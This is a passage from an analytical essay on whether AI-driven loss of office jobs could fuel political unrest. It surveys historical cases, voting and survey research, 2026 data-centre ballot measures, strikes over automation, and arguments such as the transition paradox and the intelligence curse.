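Comparing places within a single country avoids some of these problems, because it includes places where little happened. For more than 1,300 years, China chose officials by an exam on the Confucian classics. Men who passed even the first level joined the gentry, which exempted them from taxes and corporal punishment and opened up work as teachers or officials' assistants. At least two million men registered for each round of the first-level exam, and about 30,000 passed. In September 1905, after a series of military defeats, the imperial government abruptly abolished the whole system in favour of Western-style schooling.

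Each of China's 262 prefectures (districts one level below a province) had a quota of passes, which had hardly changed even as populations grew at different rates. A man's chances of passing therefore depended on where he lived. In a draft of *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, Bai and Jia (2015) used the quota per head to measure how much hope each prefecture lost. They also traced the home prefectures of 1,277 people who joined the main revolutionary organisations between 1900 and 1906.

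Prefectures with generous quotas were more likely than others to produce revolutionaries only after the abolition. Afterwards, where the quota per head was about twice as high, the probability that at least one recorded revolutionary joined in a given year was 7.7 percentage points higher. The average probability was 16%. In 1911, when uprisings ended imperial rule, the same difference in quotas was associated with a probability of an early uprising that was 5 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 15%.

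Bai and Jia tested whether high-quota areas were simply more rebellious by looking at the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to 1901, an uprising against foreigners that had little to do with the exam. They found no link between quotas and that rebellion. They also found no link between quotas and changes in tax revenue after the abolition, which counts against the idea that the state had merely weakened more in high-quota areas. When they predicted quotas from the number of small rivers in a prefecture and from exam results before the quota system existed, the estimated effect of quotas roughly doubled.

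People still hoping to join the elite seem to have mattered most. The existing gentry had money to send their sons to study abroad, and the government began giving foreign-educated men titles like the old ones. A commoner who had spent years memorising the classics had no such alternative. Quotas also had a stronger effect where people shared a dialect, presumably because they could organise more easily. Bai and Jia's published version (2016) reaches the same conclusion about would-be elites.

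This is the strongest evidence that closing a route to high status can feed a revolution, and the closest historical parallel to firms keeping their senior staff but no longer hiring juniors because of AI. The median age of members in the largest revolutionary group was 24. But the dynasty had already lost several wars, and that group had been founded only weeks before the abolition, so its early recruitment drive may account for some of the timing. There was also fewer than one recorded revolutionary for every 1,500 exam candidates, so nearly all the disappointed men stayed out of these organisations, although a small, committed group can be enough to bring down a weak state.

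Ending the exam may have caused a second kind of unrest. *The Making of Bad Gentry* links the exam's abolition to worse local government and to protests in which ordinary people turned against the educated local elite rather than following them.

### The samurai and the Satsuma rebellion

Japan is a more violent example, where the government took away an existing elite's income. The samurai were hereditary warriors who lived on stipends from their lords, and many worked as administrators. The new imperial government took over these payments when it abolished the lords' domains in 1871, and they soon consumed about a third of its revenue. Conscription ended the samurai's near-monopoly on military service in 1873. In 1876 the government banned most of them from carrying swords and replaced their stipends with bonds, which often paid far less in interest than the stipends had.

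Several groups of samurai revolted. The largest revolt began in early 1877 in Satsuma, in the far south-west, under Saigō Takamori, who had helped found the new government and then resigned from it. More than 30,000 men eventually fought on his side. A largely conscript army defeated them by September, and Saigō died in the last battle. The state survived, but it printed money to pay for the war, and the resulting inflation reduced the value of the samurai's bonds.

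Only a small minority of the nearly two million samurai and family members took up arms. Satsuma's rebels had advantages that others lacked. Samurai made up about a quarter of the local population, compared with 5% or 6% nationally, and the rebels had military training, a famous leader and sympathetic local officials. Elsewhere many samurai found work as officials, policemen or teachers. Some used newspapers to campaign for an elected parliament, despite the strict press laws of 1875.

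The bonds may also have helped limit the revolt, since they would have been worthless if the government had fallen. Displaced office workers would have neither the samurai's weapons nor their military training. An armed rising like Satsuma's seems very unlikely in a modern democracy, even if a few of these workers had a former minister to lead them.

### Schooling without good jobs in the Arab world

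The Arab Spring uprisings began in Tunisia in December 2010, after a street vendor set himself on fire and a rumour spread that he was a university graduate. The rumour was false, but many Tunisians found it believable because so many graduates couldn't find suitable work. Campante and Chor, in *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?*, note that eight of the twenty countries where average schooling had risen most since 1980 belonged to the Arab League, including Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. Countries with both large gains in schooling and high unemployment generally had the biggest protests. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, where jobs were plentiful, stayed fairly calm.

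Campante and Chor offer a second explanation, besides anger, for why educated people protest more when the job market is bad. Education gives people skills that are useful both at work and in politics. Someone whose degree earns nothing gives up much less by spending a week at demonstrations than someone with a good job does, so they may protest more even if they are no angrier than anyone else.

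Survey data from 40 countries fit this idea. People with at least some secondary education were more willing to join demonstrations in countries where schooling had risen quickly, but only if unemployment was also high. There was no such clear pattern for voting, which takes little time. In a separate study, Campante and Chor found that the link between education and protest was stronger among people who earned less than expected for their schooling and background, an extreme example being a lawyer working as a delivery driver.

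Campante and Chor also looked at changes of national leader between 1990 and 2009. A rise of about six percentage points in unemployment went with a 36% higher probability that a country would change its leader within five years. About 30% of this increase came from the combination of unemployment with rising education, and the rest from unemployment itself. They caution that they have not shown cause and effect.

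Democracies under the same pressures usually changed their leaders peacefully. Outside the Middle East, 19 countries had both large gains in schooling and high unemployment, and 13 of them changed leader between 2005 and 2009. Only two of the eight Middle Eastern countries with the same conditions did, and one was Iraq after the American-led invasion. The Middle Eastern countries averaged 1.1 on a democracy scale from 0 to 10, while the others averaged about 8.3.

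Kazakhstan was the one country outside the region that shared its lack of democracy, and Campante and Chor wrote that some instability there would not shock them. In January 2022, protests over fuel prices there turned into riots and more than 200 people died, but the government survived. China, which they also mentioned as a possible risk, has had no comparable upheaval.

### Who turned to the Nazis?

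Voting research shows that the unemployed in Weimar Germany, the republic that Hitler destroyed in 1933, turned mainly to the Communists. This contradicts the familiar story that the millions put out of work by the Depression voted for Hitler. People often use that story as proof that mass unemployment leads to fascism.

*Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) combined election results from 681 districts with census data on religion and occupation. Nazi support rose from under 3% of eligible voters in December 1924 to 31.1% in July 1932, and nearly every social group moved towards the party. The shift was largest among self-employed people, domestic employees and people who worked in a family business or on a family farm. Many of them had become much poorer but were at little risk of unemployment. Protestants were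 also far more likely than Catholics to support the Nazis.

These groups had different economic interests. The Communists offered support to the unemployed. Struggling shopkeepers had little use for unemployment benefits and feared that the Communists would seize their shops. The Nazis defended private property and blamed big business and war reparations for the shopkeepers' troubles. Domestic workers in Catholic areas mostly stayed with the Catholic parties, which had close ties to local churches and welfare programmes.

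The political scientist Jürgen Falter puts more weight on the breadth of Nazi support. As King and colleagues summarise his view, the party's core was middle class, but it also drew many workers and upper-class voters, which made it a "people's party of protest". The two accounts are compatible, because Falter describes the party's voters as a whole, while King and colleagues ask which groups shifted towards the party more than average.

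Neither account shows that displaced professionals brought Hitler to power. The self-employed included lawyers, but the census groups them with shopkeepers and small farmers. White-collar employees and civil servants didn't lean towards the Nazis much more than the country as a whole. Nazi students won control of the national student union in 1931, but there were far too few students to account for a third of the electorate. The estimates are also uncertain. Because the ballot was secret, the researchers had only 11 totals for each district, from which they had to infer the figures for 30 combinations of occupation and vote.

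Votes alone did not make Hitler chancellor either. Nazi support had slipped to 26.5% of eligible voters in November 1932. Two months later, conservative politicians who thought they could control him persuaded the president to appoint him. For the interim period, the lesson is that hardship doesn't push everyone in the same direction. An accountant who has lost her job and a self-employed designer whose fees have collapsed may want different things and follow different parties. (How threatened workers vote today is a separate question, with better data.)

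### Soviet scientists in the 1990s

Many Russian scientists lost their jobs in the 1990s but did not lead a revolt, which suggests that losing educated work is not enough to cause one. The Soviet Union had built one of the largest research systems in the world, and state funding for it collapsed when the Soviet state did in 1991. Russian organisations employed about 1.9 million people in research and development in 1990 and fewer than 900,000 by 2000. Many who kept their posts went months without pay. They included experts in nuclear and biological weapons, whose anger could have been extremely dangerous.

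Some scientists held protests and hunger strikes, but they didn't organise a revolt. Those who could move most easily went to universities abroad, particularly in the United States, Germany and Israel. Others started businesses or used their mathematics in the new banks. Many stayed on the staff of their institutes while earning a living elsewhere, so they kept a title, colleagues and the hope that funding would return. Foreign grants helped, and Western governments paid weapons experts to do civilian research, partly to keep them from selling their knowledge.

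The case has complications. Many scientists had supported the democratic movement of the late 1980s, while they still had secure jobs, so they may have had little desire for another upheaval. Russia also saw political violence. In October 1993 the president ordered tanks to fire on the parliament building, and war began in Chechnya the following year. But political rivals and separatists, rather than unemployed scientists, led these conflicts.

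In the 1990s, Russian scientists could emigrate or move into new kinds of business, options that AI might close off. If AI does research and programming everywhere, a displaced programmer can't solve the problem by moving from Moscow to Boston. The Russian case may therefore look more reassuring than it should, because those scientists had better alternatives.

### Rich democracies with older populations

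Most of the people in these revolts were young. Campante and Chor found that every Arab country with a major uprising had seen a large rise in the share of its population aged 25 to 39. Turchin's index also depends directly on the share of people in their twenties. If nothing else changes, a fall in that share from 18% to 13%, roughly the change in the United States since 1980, reduces popular pressure by 28%. Older people are more likely to have homes, savings and pensions that disorder would put at risk.

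An ageing population protects a state less from instability if the job losses fall mainly on beginners, as they have so far in the United States. An ageing country has relatively few young people, but they could share a strong grievance against older colleagues who kept their jobs. China's revolutionaries were also a tiny share of the population. Unlike them, young people in a democracy can found a party or vote out a government without risking execution.

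Goldstone doubts that modern institutions offer much protection against instability. He points to Germany in the 1930s, Chile in 1973, Iran in 1979, the Soviet Union in 1991 and Ukraine in 2014, all industrial countries with elaborate administrations. They show that a modern bureaucracy can't guarantee stability, but none of them was both a long-established democracy and rich by today's standards.

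Southern Europe after the financial crisis is a closer match. Unemployment among people under 25 in the labour force passed 50% in both Greece and Spain, and many of the unemployed had degrees. Large crowds occupied city squares, new parties ended the dominance of the old ones, and many graduates left for northern Europe. Both countries kept holding elections and accepting the results. But older workers kept more of their jobs than younger ones did, and outside lenders rescued Greece's public finances.

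No rich democracy has yet lost most of its office work, so these cases can't rule out a much worse outcome. They suggest that displaced professionals are unlikely to revolt on their own. A more plausible danger is that politicians already in power would use these professionals' anger against their rivals, as Germany's conservatives tried to use the Nazi vote.

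## How do people whose jobs are threatened vote and protest?

People in rich democracies who fear for their jobs have mostly reacted by changing how they vote, and many have moved to the right. American districts that faced heavy competition from Chinese imports became more likely to elect Republicans, and western Europeans more exposed to industrial robots gave more support to radical-right parties. Office workers might react differently, because they have more education than factory workers and live in different places. In the American elections of November 2026, the clearest votes against AI were local votes against data centres, though many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than jobs.

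### Factory closures and Congress

By Kinder's count, American manufacturing lost roughly 8 million jobs over about three decades, while the economy added more than five times as many. But the losses hit particular towns very hard, and she thinks they partly caused the populist movements of the past decade.

The best evidence for such a link comes from trade. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) measured how much Chinese competition had grown in each American labour market, giving more weight to industries that employed more people there. They isolated the part of this growth that came from China's rising capacity to export, since imports can also rise because Americans are buying more. They compared a district more exposed than three quarters of the country with one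 more exposed than only a quarter.

Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican to the House of Representatives rose by 11.8 percentage points more in the district more exposed to imports than in the less exposed one. The true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about 23 points. The effect did not appear until the 2010 election, when the surge in imports was largely over, but it lasted until at least 2016.

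Republicans won these seats without a clear rise in their overall share of the vote. They seem to have gained votes in competitive districts and lost votes in districts already safe for one party. In presidential elections, the same kind of comparison shows a Republican gain of only about one percentage point. But in a separate calculation, Autor and colleagues estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016, and with them the presidency, if imports had grown half as much. The calculation assumes that imports affected the result only through the local vote.

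Trade also pushed politics towards the extremes. Donations from left-wing donors grew by about 35% more in the more exposed district, and those from right-wing donors by about 23% more, while donations from moderates showed no clear change. Exposed areas with a white majority turned to conservative Republicans, while those where most people belonged to ethnic minorities turned to liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats did worse in both. Voters may have split this way because groups were competing for scarce public money, or because hardship strengthened ethnic loyalties that politicians could exploit. Autor and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart.

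### Robots and the radical right

In Europe, workers who lost out to robots turned to nationalists, although they had less obvious reason to than workers who lose out to foreign competition. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied 13 western European countries from the late 1990s to the mid-2010s. To measure each person's exposure to robots, they estimated what work someone of that age, education and region would probably have done before robots spread. They combined this with how easily machines could do that work and how fast the country was installing robots. They didn't use people's current jobs because someone who had already lost factory work might now be driving a van.

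People at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th. Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, calls this a very strong effect because average support for these parties was only about 5%. With support that low, most of the exposed workers still voted for other parties. The gap between the most and least exposed people was over 3 points in Lombardy in 2006 and as much as 6.5 points in the north of France in 2002.

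The link remained when the researchers allowed for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and a sense of lost status. An earlier version, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), also found that people exposed to automation were less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics.

Weaker unions may help explain why this discontent became support for the right, as Stanig told PsyPost he suspected in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. A later study, *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (2025), found that between 2002 and 2018 union membership fell in the western European regions most exposed to robots, because the mix of jobs there changed. Unions had connected workers to political parties, usually on the left, so the decline left fewer workers with that connection. Most American office workers have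 never had a union to connect them to a party.

### Fearing a fall and having fallen

People who turn to the populist right often still have jobs. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) studied routine workers, including clerks as well as craftsmen and machine operators. He used surveys that followed the same people in Germany, Switzerland and the UK over several years, so he could compare each person's politics before and after a change of job.

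In early versions of the paper, Kurer reported that workers who stayed in shrinking occupations were drawn to conservative and right-wing populist parties. This support faded once they left routine work, whether they moved up or down. Those who lost their jobs cared more about economic help. Similarly, in Weimar Germany, the unemployed turned mainly to the Communists, while struggling shopkeepers turned to the Nazis. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the present: the risk of losing a job threatens a person's social status and is more strongly associated with far-right support than hardship itself.

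Many more people can fear losing their jobs than actually lose them. According to an article on the LSE's blog, routine jobs mostly disappear through normal turnover, and only a minority of routine workers become unemployed. AI seems to be reducing office work in the same way, and the remaining workers can see that colleagues who leave are not replaced. If Kurer is right, these remaining workers could change an election more than those who have left.

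The graduates who never get hired don't fit either of Kurer's groups, because they have no position to defend and haven't lost a job. We therefore can't infer from his results how they will vote.

### Why warnings about automation change so little

Telling people that machines threaten their jobs has had little effect on their politics. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three survey experiments in which only some participants read about automation. The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) reports that the information neither reduced opposition to globalisation nor raised support for policies to prepare workers. Axios's *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was the bigger danger.

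Zhang and Anil Menon later tried the same approach with AI, in an experiment that UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes. They gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it more believable. None of the forecasts much changed what people wanted from the government. But ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* dates the survey to March 2024, when AI was far less capable and few people had seen it affect their own workplace.

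Other studies do find an effect. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a column republished by Naked Capitalism, describes an experiment in which fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution. They also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found little extra demand for compensation among worried workers, but they did want the government to slow technological change. The two studies disagree about redistribution, but in both, worried workers wanted to protect the jobs they already had.

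Zhang's results don't contradict the research on robots and voting, because a survey experiment tests the effect of reading a few paragraphs, while the voting studies measure the effect of living with fewer good jobs for years. Voters can also react to their troubles without knowing the cause. A factory worker hurt by automation, for example, can vote for an anti-immigration party without blaming robots. *Misattributed blame?*, a study of attitudes to globalisation, argues that people who lose out economically often blame the wrong cause and then demand policies that do little to help them.

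Such mistakes may be less common with AI, because office workers use the technology themselves and companies publicly attribute job cuts to it. Companies sometimes do this when AI isn't the reason, so workers could blame AI for losses that high interest rates caused, the opposite of the mistake factory workers made.

### Who expects AI to take their job?

Office workers are more likely than manual workers to expect AI to replace them. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India. About 40% of office workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Younger workers felt more at risk than older ones. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, the AI company that supported the survey.

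People who expected AI to replace them were no more likely than others to support a right-wing or populist party, once Jacobs allowed for age, education, income and country. One reason may be that many of them weren't afraid. Among those who expected to be replaced, 44% of people who value their work chiefly for its purpose also thought AI would be good for the number of jobs in their industry, compared with 23% of people who work mainly for the pay. In the British part of the survey, people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to call the political and economic system rigged. These are correlations, and pessimistic people may expect the worst from both AI and politicians.

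Education may also steer office workers away from the populist right. In the same survey, graduates had about 39% lower odds of supporting a right-wing or populist party than similar people without degrees. An unemployed analyst might therefore join a left-wing campaign for taxes on AI companies, or stay with her old party and demand more from it. Losing her job could also change her views, which a survey of people who still have jobs can't measure.

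Some people may withdraw from politics instead. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), Granulo, Raff and Fuchs analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Most respondents thought that AI destroyed more jobs than it created, and they were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology than the others. The researchers also ran experiments in the UK and the US, with about 1,200 people in each. Participants who read that AI replaces workers reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to take part in decisions about AI's future than those who read that it creates jobs.

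The experiments compared bad news with good news, so part of the difference could come from good news raising trust. They also measured reactions to a text, which may fade within days. Still, the loss of engagement is evidence against the third link in the feared chain, in which displaced people organise. LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) reports that these effects appeared even though AI had had little impact on employment so far. The researchers think such beliefs can change. In AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo suggests that telling people democratic choices can still shape how AI affects work would help.

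### Would the backlash come faster this time?

Kinder expects the response to white-collar job losses to be immediate and loud. In her view, politicians took thirty years to respond to deindustrialisation because people in Washington and New York rarely visited the towns where it happened. Displaced professionals would be the neighbours, children, college friends and donors of the people in power.

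Access to politicians doesn't guarantee results, as one of Kinder's examples suggests. She describes a senior official at USAID, the American foreign aid agency, who earned around $200,000 a year until the government dismantled the agency. She was closer to power than almost any other worker, but this didn't save her job, and her most realistic option was to retrain as a teacher on about $80,000. Officials who lose their jobs to a hostile administration aren't typical of office workers, but the case shows that knowing lawmakers helps only if they have enough votes.

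Geography could also weaken a backlash by professionals. Chinese imports led moderate Democrats to lose seats because some of the affected districts were competitive. Kinder gives Bethesda, Brooklyn and Berkeley as examples of where displaced professionals live, and all three vote heavily Democratic. Thousands of angry votes there might not change which party wins any seat. Professionals would have more influence in party primaries and through donations, at least while they could afford to donate.

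Autor and colleagues think trade had such strong political effects because it hurt particular places and groups so badly. AI job losses are more scattered. Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, lists this scattering among the reasons Washington has moved hesitantly, along with technology companies' political donations and low union membership among white-collar workers.

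AI has nevertheless quickly become a national political issue. By June 2026 President Trump was preparing to discuss government stakes in AI companies with their leaders, and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a one-time 50% tax on the companies to create a public wealth fund. Politicians were discussing these ideas while the overall job market was still fairly healthy. Kinder seems right that politicians would notice sooner, though this may not lead them to act sooner.

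AI doesn't yet divide voters by party. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. Garekar reports a February 2026 poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which nearly two thirds of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. When both parties' voters agree on an issue, they have little reason to switch parties over it until one party offers something different. The essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, published by Free Systems, argues that the real backlash has not started yet.

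### What Americans voted against in 2026

In the midterm elections, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against development, according to a J.P. Morgan Asset Management count cited in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026). Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at the bank, wrote that "the AI buildout was on the ballot this year, and it lost." Some candidates who had supported new data centres also struggled with voters.

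These votes don't show how many people were angry about jobs. Data centres are noisy and use a lot of water and electricity, and Garekar reports that electricity bills have risen by as much as 267% over five years in some areas. Even people with no fear of AI have good reason to vote against a data centre near their home. Cameron describes the centres as a stand-in for wider worries about the cost of living, although fear of job losses also adds to the opposition to AI. The 41 measures aren't a representative sample of the country either, since opponents are most likely to force a vote where they expect to win.

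A better test would be to ask people whether they would accept a data centre with its own power supply that left their bills unchanged. Those who still objected because of jobs would be closer to the backlash Kinder predicts. Without this test, anger over bills could be mistaken for anger over work. One could also rise while the other falls, because a new data centre brings construction jobs while the software running in it threatens office jobs.

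Opposition to data centres could accidentally protect some office workers. Cameron reports an analysis by Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek for the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank. In one of its scenarios, regulation and public scepticism slow the spread of AI enough to keep its effects on employment manageable. But Aliaga noted that earlier attempts to slow data centre construction had been temporary or had struggled to advance, and companies can build elsewhere.

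Union campaigns are more directly about work. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, wants guarantees that AI will not lead to layoffs or pay cuts, and a ban on automated decisions about hiring, firing and discipline. The Communications Workers of America have won contract terms that make employers disclose automated surveillance. Journalists in an affiliated union won an arbitration case over two AI tools that had published error-filled reports without editorial review. The owner of the news website Politico had to shut the tools down in May 2026. National Nurses United, with more than 225,000 members, demands union approval for any technology that affects patient care.

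Apart from the guarantees against layoffs, these demands mostly concern how employers use AI on existing employees, so they offer little to graduates who haven't been hired. Garekar reports that law enforcement agencies in Philadelphia have warned that extremist groups could target data centres, but the warning isn't evidence that displaced workers are turning violent.

### Allies or competitors?

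Office and manual workers could agree on some demands and clash over others. The table shows where their interests would probably align or conflict during the interim period.

| Issue | Shared interest | Likely conflict |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the workplace | Limits on layoffs, pay cuts and surveillance | Office workers need protection years earlier |
| Entry to skilled trades | More training places | Newcomers want easier licensing, while tradespeople want to protect their pay |
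| Data centres | Lower electricity bills | Building workers want the contracts |
| Income support | Longer unemployment benefits | Manual workers may resent replacing a professional's salary |
| Taxes on AI companies | New money for public services | Each group wants the money for its own needs |

Income support could be the hardest issue to agree on. Kinder argues that a universal payment large enough to replace a consultant's income would leave hospitals without cleaners, and that a smaller one would leave the consultant just as angry. Jacobs's survey partly supports her argument, since about three quarters of workers said they would quit if guaranteed their full current salary. Kinder therefore wants to direct help to displaced workers. But then a care worker earning $35,000 would pay taxes to support someone who used to earn $250,000, and a politician could easily turn that into a grievance.

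Jacobs found that office and manual workers were about equally likely to value their jobs for reasons other than money, such as purpose, companionship or status. An electrician who knows what it means to be good at a job may sympathise with an accountant who has lost hers. Manual workers also have a practical reason to help, because if displaced professionals get no support, more of them will compete for delivery and care work, which could lower pay there.

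But a coalition also needs organisations to bring its members together, and in Europe robots weakened the unions that once did this. American unions still include both nurses and journalists, so they are an obvious place to start. Politicians will also offer each group someone to blame. Autor and colleagues found that the same loss of factory work moved white and minority areas in opposite political directions, so ethnic divisions could keep workers apart even where their economic interests match. A displaced designer and a worried truck driver might unite behind a campaign against AI companies, but a campaign against immigrants or supposedly pampered graduates would more likely divide them.

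## Who holds bargaining power while manual work is still needed?

While manual work still needs people, those who do it can bring the economy to a halt. Nurses, drivers, electricians and dock workers can do immediate damage by walking out, and governments still rely on police and soldiers who can refuse an order. Office workers lose this power as AI becomes able to do their jobs. They keep their votes, but they may need manual workers' help to win lasting protection. After full automation, nobody could stop production by striking, so some writers see the period before then as the last good chance to bargain.

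### Who could still stop production?

A strike puts pressure on an employer only if the work stops. If an insurer's claims clerks walk out and AI can process the claims, the insurer loses little and may find that it no longer needs the clerks. A hospital whose nurses walk out has to find temporary staff or move patients within hours. Some office workers have had similar power. Hollywood's writers halted much film and television production in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI, but AI could not have replaced them at the time.

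Many of the pandemic's essential workers are now among the least exposed to AI, a reversal that Kinder calls the "COVID inversion". AI may therefore first displace the workers society can most easily do without. Kinder adds that high earners still matter because they pay much of the tax and do much of the spending. But those who lose their incomes can no longer use that tax and spending as leverage.

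The pandemic also showed that essential workers aren't always powerful. Many grocery clerks remained poorly paid, because a shop can train a new one in days. Essential work also gives governments a reason to break or forbid strikes. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who had struck illegally, and supervisors and military controllers kept planes flying. In 2022 Congress imposed a contract on railway workers to prevent a strike.

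AI could give some manual workers more bargaining power. Data centres need electricity, cooling and repairs, so a strike by electricity workers could stop the software that keeps a bank's accounts. Commuter rail workers might lose bargaining power. Fortune reported that New York's governor asked commuters to work from home if they could during a rail strike in May 2026. If AI did most office work, such a strike would strand fewer people and do less harm.

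### What strikes over automation have won

In recent strikes, workers have won higher pay more easily than control over machines. When American dock workers struck in October 2024, their union's president demanded "absolute airtight language that there will be no automation or semi-automation", as Fortune (2024) reported. The strike ended within days. Axios' *The big labor fight over automation is here* (2024) reports that the two sides tentatively agreed to a 61.5% raise over six years and left automation for talks that could run until January. The final contract protected existing jobs but did not ban all new machinery.

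*Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) reports that 92% of Hyundai's South Korean car workers voted in June 2026 to authorise a strike, and that they wanted a veto over robots in their factories. They struck for a combined 60 hours, disrupting two shifts for about 120 hours in all. *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Hyundai lost production of about 55,200 vehicles, or 460 for each hour of disruption, and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in sales. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) reports a lower estimate from Hyundai itself, of just over 1 trillion won.

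Under the tentative agreement reported in Prokerala's *Hyundai Motor, labour union tentatively reach wage agreement* (2026), workers would get a raise of 100,000 won a month (about $72), a bonus of more than four months' pay and a further 12.5 million won each. Hyundai said that both sides regarded robotics as essential to the company's survival and had agreed to share information about new projects. Advance notice may help the union bargain, but the reported terms give it no veto over robots.

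A month-long strike by New York nurses ended in February 2026 with a tentative deal for a 12% raise and safeguards on AI. Hospitals may have found these safeguards easier to grant because they still need nurses at the bedside, whereas Hyundai hopes to use robots for much of its workers' jobs.

Unions may also protect only their own members. The World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers' union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) accuses the Hyundai union of isolating workers at other companies who faced the same threats. The site is strongly partisan, but the raise and bonuses did go to Hyundai's workforce, and graduates who can't find office jobs gain nothing from them.

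Strong unions might speed up automation. Presidente (2020) found that countries with more labour-friendly institutions invest more in industrial robots, particularly in industries where owners can't recover the money they put into a plant. These owners lose most when work stops, so they have more reason to replace workers. But *The robots strike back?*, a study of 14 European countries, cites growing evidence that automation thrives where employers and workers cooperate. A comparison of 25 rich countries on the LSE's blog links cooperative institutions, such as works councils, with both more robots and fairer outcomes. In either case, hospitals can't replace striking nurses with robots until there are robots that can do nurses' work.

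Displaced office workers are a more immediate threat to manual workers' strikes. Besides lowering pay by crowding into manual trades, they could take strikers' jobs. A delivery company could find new drivers within days, but a hospital can't replace striking nurses with former accountants, because nurses need a licence. Manual workers will therefore probably lose strike power first in the jobs that displaced people can enter most easily, and last in licensed trades.

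### Orders that people can refuse

Governments depend on their police and soldiers much as employers depend on their staff. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this dependence restrains governments. If a government badly mistreats the people from whom it recruits, its forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individuals and whole units can also refuse particular orders.

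Refusals matter most when many people make them at once. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. When the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, the authorities jailed him, and his army took part in the attack under other officers.

A robot police force would remove both restraints, but it would require some of the same advances as robot plumbers. AI could automate surveillance much sooner, because reading messages and searching camera footage is office work. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 staff and even more informers to watch 16 million people. With AI, a small team might do the same, leaving far fewer people who could refuse or warn the targets. In the interim period, a government might identify a protest's organisers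 within minutes but still need human officers to arrest them, some of whom would have relatives who had lost office jobs.

### The transition paradox

In *AI and the Transition Paradox*, the philosopher Aksel Sterri argues that the more workers AI replaces, the harder it becomes to build the institutions they would then need. He thinks it is fairly easy to describe a good replacement for wages, but hard to get powerful people to agree to it. One proposal, from Sam Altman of OpenAI, is a basic income paid for by taxes on companies and property.

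Optimists such as the psychologist Steven Pinker expect growth to bring more social support, since countries spend more on education, health and social insurance as they get richer. Sterri replies that workers had to fight for this spending. They could organise and stop production, political leaders feared revolution, especially after Russia's in 1917, and full employment strengthened workers' bargaining position. If automation displaced workers on a mass scale, strikes would be less effective and competition for the remaining jobs would push down wages. The government would then collect less tax on those wages and be more likely to cut spending than to introduce a basic income.

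The paradox would only partly hold in the interim period. Manual workers could still strike, and a shortage of electricians would give electricians the advantage that full employment once gave workers in general. But the workers with the most bargaining power would not be those who most needed new institutions. A displaced analyst would have to rely on her vote or persuade nurses and drivers to strike for her benefit as well as their own.

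### What would be left after full automation

*The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, compares AI to oil. In countries that live on oil revenue, rulers often neglect their people because they don't need them to be productive. The argument has five steps:

1. Governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits, or because people can threaten their hold on power.
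2. AI that replaces labour would bring in the money without the people.
3. The economic reason to pay for schools, wages and welfare would then disappear.
4. Surveillance and cheap drones would make revolt less of a threat, which would weaken the political reason too.
5. Competition would punish any state that kept spending on its people anyway.

Drago and Laine allow for a short period in which people do manual work and AI does the rest, until robots improve. The second step would then be incomplete, because employers would still need healthy, trained people for physical jobs, though they would have much less reason to pay for law schools.

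Oil states have turned out very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research that attributes Oman's generosity to its rulers' fear of revolt, and they doubt that such fear would survive automated policing. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, shares its oil revenue widely. These cases suggest that institutions built before the money arrives can last, although Norway still depends on its citizens' work.

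Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument, in which people lose influence even though nobody sets out to take it from them. They make six claims:

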